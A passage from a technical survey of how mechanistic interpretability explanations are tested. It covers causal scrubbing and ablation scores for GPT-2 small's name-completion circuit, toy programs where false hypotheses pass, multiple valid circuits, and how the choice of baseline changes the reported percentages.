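The paper itself reported a weakness in the 87% score. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit. To tell the two circuits apart, the researchers removed the same heads from each circuit and from the whole model, then compared the results. The full circuit matched the model more closely than the simpler one when they removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest mismatch, the full circuit's logit difference was off by as much as 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference of the intact model.

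### 50% and 22%

Variengien used the circuit diagram as the hypothesis for causal scrubbing. Paths in the diagram received the real prompt, and all other paths received a prompt from the same template with a different subject and indirect object. As in most of the induction experiments, the hypothesis specified paths but not features.

In the first experiment, MLPs could carry information along any path, since the paper had made no claims about them. Attention heads could pass information only through the queries, keys, values and positions in the diagram. The scrubbed model's average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original model's.

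The second experiment also restricted the MLPs. The name movers' keys and values could still use the first MLP at the positions of the two names, and several early inputs to the circuit, including the queries of the S-inhibition heads, were left unrestricted. Within the circuit, heads could affect each other only through direct connections. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%.

Results varied widely across the 100 examples in each experiment, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first and 64 in the second. The standard error of each average is only about 6 points, so the difference between 50% and 22% is unlikely to be chance. But the scrubbed model was unreliable on individual prompts. If the logit differences were normally distributed, it would have preferred the wrong name about 19% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second.

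Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than it had seemed from the 87% score, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and cannot be described briefly.

### Why the two tests disagree

One reason Variengien gave is that resampling does more damage than averaging here. A head's average output favours no particular name, but its output on another prompt carries information about that prompt's names, which later heads may use.

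His other reason is that causal scrubbing selects paths, while the earlier test kept or removed whole heads at given positions. When the earlier test kept an induction head at the second "John", every later component could read its output, including the name movers. Causal scrubbing blocks that direct path to the name movers, because in the circuit diagram the information goes through the S-inhibition heads.

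Later work supports the first reason more clearly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the published circuit with different replacement values, but replaced whole heads each time rather than paths. The circuit scored 95.6% with mean ablation and 64.4% with resampling. The paper defines 0% as the performance of a model with everything ablated, so its scores are hard to compare directly with Variengien's, but the 31-point gap is nearly as large as the one he found.

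The evidence on the second reason is mixed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared replacing whole heads with replacing individual connections between them. Scores were substantially higher when individual connections were replaced, even though this test also cuts connections that the diagram omits between heads in the circuit. The median was well over 100% when the test used the circuit's token positions. Some of the severed connections were presumably reducing the logit difference. Those experiments drew replacements from prompts with three different names, while Variengien used prompts with two new ones, so they don't rule out his explanation. But they show that a more precise intervention can produce a higher score.

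### Averages that hide individual prompts

A reviewer of the original paper objected that it compared the average logit differences of the model and the circuit instead of averaging the absolute gap between them on each prompt. The path patching group later used this stricter kind of measure for induction heads. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. The circuit scores 100%, although it is off by 2 each time. Lawrence Chan, who helped answer the reviews, thought comparing averages was right for this task but agreed that the circuit does not do well on the stricter measure.

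The score also depends on whether the percentages are calculated before or after averaging over prompts. In the same example, the circuit recovers 300% of the logit difference on the first prompt and 60% on the second, and averaging those percentages gives 180%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that calculating the percentages first also gave much higher scores for the real circuit. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that mention the subject first, and its score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages.

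The circuit does consistently poorly on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for prompts on which the circuit's output differed most from the model's. The worst cases were far worse than the average, even though the prompts came from the original task, and some of the failures involved romantic contexts.

### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argued that most ablations exaggerate a component's importance. Replacing its output deletes information about the current input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the output of component A with the constant a* that does the least harm:

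a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with A set to a, original model)

Here L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. Because the replacement is a constant, it still removes all of the component's information about the current prompt. If another replacement that also carries no information about the prompt does more damage, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. For the median head or MLP on the name task, optimal ablation had 33% of the effect of mean ablation and 18% of the effect of resampling.

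Their results for whole circuits also depended heavily on the replacement. They used an algorithm to search for good circuits with a given number of connections. With 1,000 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The published circuit also looked better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the published circuit's, while under the other methods even smaller circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower.

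Li and Janson took this as evidence for their method, because the hand-traced circuit presumably contains the important parts. But they were assuming much of what a faithfulness test is supposed to check. Spoofing also means something different in causal scrubbing, where any harm from a misleading output is evidence against the claim that a head is irrelevant. Optimal ablation is more forgiving because it measures how well the model could do without the head.

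The published circuit's scores now include:

| Test | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation of heads | Wang and colleagues | 87% |
| Causal scrubbing, MLPs free | Variengien | 50% |
| Causal scrubbing, MLPs restricted | Variengien | 22% |
| Mean ablation of heads | Zhang and colleagues | 95.6% |
| Resampling ablation of heads | Zhang and colleagues | 64.4% |
| Optimal ablation of heads | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% |

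### A standard benchmark

The name task is one of four in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. The benchmark pairs each of its fixed prompts with an altered prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Mueller and colleagues say the altered prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for example, the circuit has to account for why the model prefers the right name to the random one.

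The benchmark also has separate measures for how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the model's behaviour, both of which researchers had called faithfulness. Leaving out the negative name movers can improve a circuit's score on the first measure, but the second should penalise their absence because they are part of how GPT-2 small works.

For the second measure, the researchers evaluate circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and average how far their scores are from a perfect match. Zero is best, and randomly chosen circuits in GPT-2 small scored 0.75. Edge attribution patching, a search method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, scored 0.03 when it used activations from the paired prompts, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. The final test used the paired prompts in every case, which favours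 a search that used them too. The result shows that a circuit can look poor when researchers find it with one kind of ablation and test it with another, but not that paired prompts are the best replacement in general.

The number of heads in a circuit also depends on the chosen success threshold, and models of the same design can have different circuits for the same behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from a second prompt, make the model give the second prompt's answer. It tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads. GPT-2 small needed three heads, all of them S-inhibition heads. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, needed only two, although all six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. When the required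 success rate was above 95%, some of the five also needed three.

### When both names are repeated

The proposed algorithm outputs the name that is not repeated, so it gives no answer when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues used this to design harder prompts, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary something. The model's average logit difference fell to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect. The researchers had used the circuit to predict a weakness correctly, though they admitted they could have found these examples without it. The model still chose correctly on more than three quarters of the prompts, which the algorithm does not explain.

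*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit itself on such prompts. The circuit recovered 90% of the model's logit difference on ordinary prompts, 129% when the indirect object appeared twice and 259% when it appeared three times. It chose the right name almost every time, but outperforming the model makes it a less accurate description of the model.

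The test is part of the cause. The circuit includes duplicate-token heads only at the second mention of the subject, so mean ablation removes the signal that the indirect object is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads then suppress only the subject. The paper calls this effect "S2 Hacking", after the subject's second position. New circuits for the altered prompts contained all the same heads and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original, so the model mostly reuses the same heads and connections.

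A 2026 forum analysis repeated the name less conspicuously, comparing prompts in which John and Mary go to "Mary Park" with prompts in which they go to somewhere like "Cedar Park". Across 128 matched pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John".

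Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it. The S-inhibition heads must also use some information about which repeated name is the subject, and the three-step algorithm leaves that out. Wang and colleagues had said they did not understand these heads' attention patterns. The analysis relied on observing the heads without ablating any, so it doesn't identify the missing information.

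### The model's own mistakes

A circuit scores well on logit difference by favoring the right name, even when GPT-2 small chooses the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the circuit's choices separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes on 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its mistakes.

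To find what was missing, they searched for heads to add back at particular positions. With 63 additions, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same structure reproduced a median of 29% of mistakes, so the improvement did not come just from making the circuit larger.

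Most of the recovered mistakes depended on what the S-inhibition heads received. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the changes in these heads' signal to the original circuit, the circuit made the same wrong choice as the model on 120 of the 137 newly recovered mistakes. Replacing the information from the sentence's object, such as "bone", with information from "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The proposed algorithm uses only names, so it can't explain why the object would change the answer.

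The additions also helped under resampling, raising agreement on the model's correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. The published circuit therefore loses performance under the harsher test partly because it leaves out heads that influence its own parts.

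## Tests on programs whose workings are known

Nobody fully understands how GPT-2 small works, so nobody can say whether 87%, 50% or 22% is the right score for its name-completion circuit. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing causal scrubbing on programs they wrote themselves. Because they already know the correct explanation, they can introduce errors into it and see whether the score falls. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) reports such experiments on a few small programs, run with Redwood Research's code.

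The first program adds four digits in the order ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a program could take the digits. Under one hypothesis, the first addition combines x0 and x2. On the input (4, 9, 6, 1), the program's first sum is 4 + 9 = 13. The test can then replace this sum with the first sum from any input whose first and third digits also add up to 10. On (5, 2, 5, 8) the first sum is 7, so swapping it in changes the final answer from 20 to 14.

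The true hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, measured as the average squared error. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2, compared with about 66 expected for two unrelated sums of four random digits. The more additions a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its loss. Swapping x0 and x1 was the only change that did not raise the loss, because x0 + x1 equals x1 + x0.

As with the list-sorting network, causal scrubbing accepts any one-node hypothesis that matches the program's output on every input in the dataset, however the program computes it. Another program in the study takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1. The hypothesis was a single node that checks whether x0 is greater than x1, and its loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. The two checks always agree on positive numbers, so the hypothesis is not false, but a reader could easily conclude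 from it that the program compares the numbers directly, when it first computes their reciprocals.

The agreement holds only on the data used in the test, as with the rival rules for judging parentheses. On the input (2, −1), x0 is greater than x1, but 1/x0 is not less than 1/x1.

### Gains that cancel losses

In two other experiments, a hypothesis passed even though it predicted the wrong outputs. The first uses the XOR task, in which the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The program gets this wrong half the time because it just returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, so the test may swap any two inputs with the same second bit:

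| Input | Right answer | Program's answer | Program's error | Scrubbed model runs on | Scrubbed answers | Average scrubbed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 00 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 or 11 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

The scrubbed model does worse than the original on inputs 00 and 10 and better on 01 and 11. Both models have an average error of 0.5, and the researchers counted this as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined here, because shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

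The second program does better than chance. It receives three digits and a last number that is either 1 or −1, and it should return their sum, but it always adds 2 too many. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. The scrubbed model therefore takes that number from a random input, and four cases are equally likely:

| Real last number | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
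| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

Replacing 1 with −1 lowers the sum by 2, which happens to correct the program's mistake. Replacing −1 with 1 doubles the mistake. The average error is still 2, compared with 6.0 for shuffled labels, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. The match is exact only because the error is absolute. With squared errors, scrubbing would raise the loss from 4 to 6, but the baseline would be 55.5, so the false hypothesis would still recover 96%.

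Cancellation can only occur in a program that makes mistakes, because swaps can't improve a perfect answer. The parenthesis checker had a loss of 0.0003, so almost no cancellation could occur. Some is always possible in a language model, because it can never predict every next token.

### Information and noise

The appendix by Redwood Research describes a guessing game in which a false hypothesis makes a model look far better than it is. The model receives a number and a game mode, which is EASY or HARD with equal probability. It has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code that it has no idea how to compute, or answer "I don't know". The scores are:

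| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A blind guess earns 0.5 on average in EASY mode and loses 5 in HARD mode. The best policy is therefore to guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, which scores 0.25 on average.

The false hypothesis is that the model gives its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. If the reference input is HARD and its correct answer is 1, the test can replace it with any input for which the hypothesis predicts an output of 1. Half of these are HARD inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1, which earns 10 points. The average in HARD mode therefore rises from 0 to 5. In EASY mode it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half the replacements are HARD inputs. Overall, the scrubbed model scores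 2.63, more than ten times the model's real score. The model still can't compute the hash, and the correct answers come from the hypothesis, which the test uses to choose the replacements.

A score far above the original model's would normally make a researcher suspicious. But the same kind of gain can also offset damage elsewhere, so a hypothesis that leaves out something important could still score near 100%.

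Splitting noise into parts can create a surplus too. In a simplified version of an example from Redwood Research, a neuron has to represent two quantities at once. The network should output x1² + x2², but the neuron computes (x1 + x2)², which adds an unwanted 2·x1·x2. Suppose this term is 2 on half the inputs and −2 on the rest, so the squared error is always 4. If the hypothesis treats the term as unexplained noise, the test replaces it with its value on a random input, and the average squared error is still 4.

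The hypothesis could also represent the noise as x1·x2 + x1·x2, with each half sampled from a separate input. Each half is then independently 1 or −1, so the two cancel half the time and the average error falls to 2. With 100 parts, it would fall to 0.04. The same kind of averaging raised the scores of experiments 3c and 3d on the parenthesis checker.

### Adversaries and worst cases

Redwood Research had hoped that causal scrubbing could check explanations the way a proof checker checks mathematical proofs, but concluded that an efficient test that rejects every false explanation is probably impossible. As a weaker goal, it suggested letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes much. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if the original hypothesis and the adversary's addition both permit it. The idea of using an adversary came mostly from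 the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

In the guessing game, the adversary can add the game mode to the hypothesis. HARD inputs then swap only with HARD inputs, and the score returns to 0.25. In the noise example, the adversary can require both halves to come from the same input, which restores the error of 4. In the XOR task, the adversary can forbid swaps between 01 and 11 but still allow them between 00 and 10. The scrubbed model then makes new errors in addition to its old ones, and the average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

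This adversary can't expose the false hypothesis about the sum. Within each group of inputs, 1 replaces −1 as often as −1 replaces 1, so the average error stays at 2 however the adversary divides the inputs into groups.

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, readers and the method's creators discussed choosing the worst swap that the hypothesis permits instead of a random one. For the sum, this could mean always using 1 as the last number, which raises the average error to 3. Using a single replacement for each group of interchangeable inputs doesn't help with XOR, because the right answers in each group are 0 and 1 and any fixed answer is wrong half the time. Choosing the worst replacement separately for each input catches both errors:

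| Test | XOR | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original program's average error | 0.5 | 2 |
| Causal scrubbing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Adversary adds the most damaging detail | 0.75 | 2 |
| Worst single replacement for each group | 0.5 | 3 |
| Worst replacement for each input | 1 | 3 |
| Average absolute change in error | 0.5 | 1 |

The easiest remedy is the stricter measure in the last row, which comes from the path patching work on induction heads. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends examining individual examples in this way, and Redwood Research's staff had already started to do so.

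The other remedies have larger drawbacks. The worst case is a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. If a description fits 98% of the permitted replacements, its worst-case score depends only on the other 2%, so a nearly correct account of the parenthesis checker would probably get a terrible score.

Since researchers may rewrite the network's graph, the adversary should be able to as well. But if the two sides draw the network in incompatible ways, nobody knows how to combine their hypotheses. Redwood Research called this a pretty bad problem and said ARC had worked on it for a while without solving it. Redwood also had no settled way to reward specific explanations, though it considered a budget for how much randomness a hypothesis may remove. It expected that, by default, humans would be unable to understand the resulting explanations.

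One of the method's creators later regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. They wrote that it would have been better to say that the method uses a hypothesis to compute a strong prediction, which researchers can compare with the truth. In both cancellation examples, a false hypothesis leads to a true prediction.

### Average loss or the outputs themselves

Several readers asked why causal scrubbing compares the two models' average losses rather than their outputs on each input. One imagined a network that has learned sin(x) but is scored on data where the right answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, sin(x) and cos(x) both have an average squared error of 0.5. A hypothesis under which the scrubbed model outputs cos(x) would therefore recover 100% of the loss, although the average squared difference between the two functions is 1.

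The authors replied that the measure should fit the question. Squared error against 0 suits explaining why the network does as badly as it does on this data, and cos(x) does equally badly. A researcher explaining why the network outputs sin(x) should measure its distance from sin(x). The reader answered that nobody knows in advance what function a large network computes.

The authors also argued that comparing outputs would not solve the problem. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components, a hypothesis that includes only one of the positive components would match the outputs exactly and miss the other two. They accepted that comparing outputs would let fewer false hypotheses pass, but thought this was not worth making researchers explain a lot of noise. Loss is also meaningful in itself, whereas people rarely care about the distance between two models' outputs.

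The reasoning is that a researcher might want to know why a model does well on its validation data in order to predict whether it will do well on new data. Knowing about random interference inside the network, or about a heuristic that sometimes fires without changing average performance, doesn't help with that prediction.

A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* disputed this last step, arguing that a leftover memorised circuit might be harmless on average on one dataset but ruin performance on another. A very general solution might also contain many checks for exceptions that hardly matter on a narrow dataset, and an explanation that left them out could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the network won't generalise. This objection is strong because it accepts the paper's own purpose, and parts that make no net difference on the test data can matter a great deal for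 predicting behaviour on other data.

### Many explanations that pass

A test could reject every false prediction and still accept several incompatible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to enumerate every candidate. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR perfectly, they found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each circuit's neurons, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

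They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that could implement each one. They used interchange interventions, as in Geiger's method, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling after four gates. The last layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues doubted that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem of multiple explanations, since another may have only one more node. They also noted that a researcher who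 only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

They did not use causal scrubbing, and removing the rest of a network is a lenient test when several pathways can each perform the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and proposes more targeted interventions. Resampling can help because it reveals redundant parts that zeroing misses, as in the earlier example of a network trained with dropout.

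Tests on language models also show that results can depend heavily on which values replace the original activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 neurons in a small model answering questions about capital cities, which cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the same 12 neurons' values with their values from other questions also did almost nothing, because their activations were nearly constant. The neurons affected the model's answers, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

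In a second experiment, Yavuz copied activations from one question into another to change the answer, then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. These replacements were real activations, so resampling does not guarantee a unique explanation either.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that differed as much as possible. On the name-completion task, they found one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit, yet both chose the right name every time. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 such circuits.

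These circuits only had to favor the right name when everything outside them was set to zero. The researchers repeated a standard search, changing only the order in which it visited the attention heads. The resulting circuits shared 4% of their connections under zero ablation, and still only 29% when more realistic activations, taken from altered prompts, replaced the zeros.

When Chen and colleagues used another search method to optimise only the choice of name, the two most different circuits shared 6.4% of their connections. When the method had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the two most different shared 34%. The circuits also grew from about 320 connections to 499 and were slightly less accurate on the task. The researchers attributed the greater agreement to connections that preserve the overall output and have little to do with the task. Comparing outputs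 reduced the number of rival explanations, but with the trade-off Redwood Research described.

Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits differed in their connections but worked about equally well on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits reproduced at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

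Accuracy also depended on how strictly the circuits were run. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised it by up to 85 percentage points. An earlier comparison had found the opposite for the published name-completion circuit, which scored higher when the test replaced individual connections.

The methods closest to causal scrubbing search for a way to translate a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm, which gives them a further weakness. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. With flexible translations, even language models with random weights matched the name-completion algorithm perfectly. Causal scrubbing uses no translation, but it lets researchers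 rewrite the network's graph, which leaves some of the same room for empty explanations.

Restricting the translation to straight lines in activation space helps but does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject and connects to nothing. Its value is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Its value is −0.5 for both nouns, and anything above 0 produces "are". Suppose a researcher runs the model on "man" and swaps in the activation from "woman" along the diagonal between the two directions. The gender neuron differs by 2 between the nouns, and the swap splits this difference equally, adding 1 to each direction. The verb direction rises to 0.5, and the model outputs "are". Gender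 seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found real cases of such false features in verb agreement and two-digit addition.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often a search is misled by such shortcuts by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers knew that the models did not normally use them. On a task about gendered pronouns, a trained search depended mostly on the planted pathways for 81% to 100% of its successes when those pathways worked through abnormal neuron activity. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual neurons, but in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one restricted search's successes on verb agreement did. Checking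 neurons individually can also miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

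## What the missing share means

A false explanation can score 100%, but most explanations of real networks score less. The parenthesis account scored 72%, the simple account of induction 35% and the name-completion circuit 50%. How serious the shortfall is depends first on what level of performance the researchers counted as 0%.

### One loss, several percentages

On every scale, the missing share is a fraction:

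missing share = (scrubbed loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The experiment determines the top of the fraction, and the researchers choose the baseline at the bottom. For the parenthesis checker they chose the loss with shuffled labels, 4.30. A simple program could do much better than that. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, it could ignore the string and always give "balanced" a probability of 26%. Its loss would be

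0.26 × 1.35 + 0.74 × 0.30 = 0.573

where 1.35 and 0.30 are the penalties for giving the right answer probabilities of 26% and 74%. With this constant guess as the 0% mark, the bottom of the fraction is 7.5 times smaller, so every missing share is 7.5 times larger:

| Experiment | Loss | Measured from shuffled labels | Measured from a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b: extended count test | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
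| 1a: plain count test | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| 3b: horizon test by position, adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| 3a: horizon test by position | 0.97 | 77% | −69% |
| 4: everything together | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

On the original scale, a hypothesis has to recover 87% just to match the constant guess. Only four of the nine experiments did, and three of those four beat it by little more than their sampling error. The hypotheses rank in the same order on both scales, but the gaps between them differ greatly in size. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score by 5 points on the original scale and 39 on the other.

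One of the researchers later pointed out that the most complete hypothesis does worse than a constant guess, and said the original results should have included this comparison. The researcher still found the explanation meaningful. Causal scrubbing swaps in activations that the network really produces, so the scrubbed model stays about as confident as the original, and its mistakes add a lot to the loss. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs to match its real accuracy would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

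The published figures give some support to this. In experiment 4, the scrubbed model judged 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. If its errors account for nearly all of the 1.22 loss, the average loss per error is about 6.8 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.1%. A program that gave the same answers with 82% confidence in each would have a loss of 0.47, or 18% on the constant-guess scale. The explanation therefore captures something about which strings are balanced, though much less than 72% suggests. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, did not object to scores of this kind, but thought nobody else should be expected to care about "worse-than-rock numbers" without very extensive justification.

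In *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads*, the baseline is much stricter, and the full scale is only 0.053 nats. The simple account recovered 0.019 nats and left 0.034 unexplained. The later refinements left 0.020, 0.013, 0.005, 0.007 and 0.006.

A loose baseline would have made all these hypotheses look excellent. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. If that loss counts as 0%, the simple hypothesis recovers 99.7%, but the model with its induction heads disabled recovers 99.5%. The published losses may be too low because of how the researchers averaged them. If they were ten times higher, the two figures would be 96% and 94%, and the scale would still barely distinguish the simple hypothesis from disabling the induction heads.

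The parenthesis results allow a stricter baseline too. The claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their count from head 0.0 scored 88%, but on a scale from the 84% of its random-string control to the 93% of experiment 1b, it recovers only about 40%. (Some of the shortfall comes from other inputs that the experiment replaced at the same time.)

The percentages for the name-completion circuit are shares of the intact model's difference between two logits, which can be converted to odds. The intact model favours the right name by about 35 to 1. At 87% the odds are 22 to 1, at 50% they are 6 to 1, and at 22% they are 2.2 to 1. The circuit at 50% still favours the right name on average, but at about a sixth of the original odds.

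### What could be missing

Redwood Research took the shortfall on the parenthesis checker as a sign that its hypothesis left out some of the paths information takes or slightly misidentified the features the network uses. The experiments also suggest that the test may have magnified a small error, or that the network's behaviour may vary with context in so many ways that no short description covers it.

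**Omitted paths.** The name-completion hypothesis and nearly all the induction hypotheses made claims only about paths, so a wrongly identified feature can't explain their shortfalls. Restoring a path shows whether it matters but not what it carries. In the induction experiments, the score for the queries rose by eleven points when the researchers stopped scrubbing four first-layer heads. Ten of those points had been missing only because the earlier hypothesis misdescribed the simple behavior of three heads, which in effect attend to the current token.

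In the test of the name-completion circuit, restricting the paths through the MLPs lowered the score from 50% to 22%. Much of the surviving performance therefore depended on those paths, but the test did not show what they compute. A circuit can also omit important connections while including unneeded ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that two published circuits approximated the model almost as well after losing 20% of their connections.

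The plain count test, which scored 88%, used a slightly wrong feature. The researchers could measure this error only because their earlier work had given them a better feature to compare. If they had not thought of the better feature, the five percentage points lost to the error would have looked like the effect of an omitted path.

Drawing head 2.1's input from up to 40 strings instead of one magnified an error in the parenthesis hypothesis and lowered its score by 16 points. Correcting the description of head 0.0 recovered seven of those points. The remaining nine could come from a wrong rule at a few positions or a tiny imprecision at every position, and the score would be the same either way.

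*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a published dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, with recurring disagreement about this kind of error. Nanda asked whether the lost performance came from a different algorithm or from clumsy ablations. Any replacement gives the network somewhat unusual inputs. Resampling can insert strange information, and a network that relies on one head partly cancelling another may behave badly when only one of them changes. The reply favored the simpler reading, that the explanation is wrong in an important way.

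The Redwood side of the dialogue was open, in theory, to retraining the rest of the network, or fitting a linear function on top of the explanation, before measuring the loss. This resembles the proposal to rescale the parenthesis checker's outputs. If a small adjustment restored most of the performance, the information would already have been present. But retraining changes the network, and the retrained parts could learn to perform computations that the explanation left out.

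Some of the missing share may come from behaviour that has no short description. The previous-token head in the induction experiments has many exceptions to its usual rule. A rough description of a few of them recovered half of the performance lost through the keys when the hypothesis ignored every exception. Adding more rules would probably recover more, but each would help less and make the explanation longer. Variengien suspected something similar about the paths left out of the name-completion circuit.

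Many small exceptions can leave as much loss unexplained as one overlooked algorithm. To tell which is responsible, researchers have to look at where the loss occurs. The path patching group did this and found parroting, a single behaviour that accounted for part of the shortfall on induction heads.

In an example from the dialogue, by contrast, one head in GPT-2 small lowers the probability of a token that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. Researchers found that this behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, while a more specific account of how the head works covers 30% to 40%. Nanda recalled that when they looked at a random sample of the cases where the head helped most, nearly everything their rule had missed was a variant of copy suppression, such as a word that the tokenizer had split differently. A shortfall of that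 kind is much less worrying than a hidden second algorithm, but the percentages alone would not have shown the difference.

### Why the shortfalls don't add up

There is no unique way to divide the missing share among the faults responsible for it. In the simple account of induction, the claims about queries, keys and values fell short by 49, 21 and 10 points when the researchers tested them separately. Those add up to 80 points, but the three claims fell short by 65 when tested together.

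The scores for the separate claims roughly multiply, so the value of repairing one claim depends on whether the others are still wrong. Using that rule, the repairs would be worth:

| Claim repaired | Gain if the other two are still wrong | Gain if the other two are already right |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 35 points | 49 points |
| Keys | 10 points | 21 points |
| Values | 4 points | 10 points |

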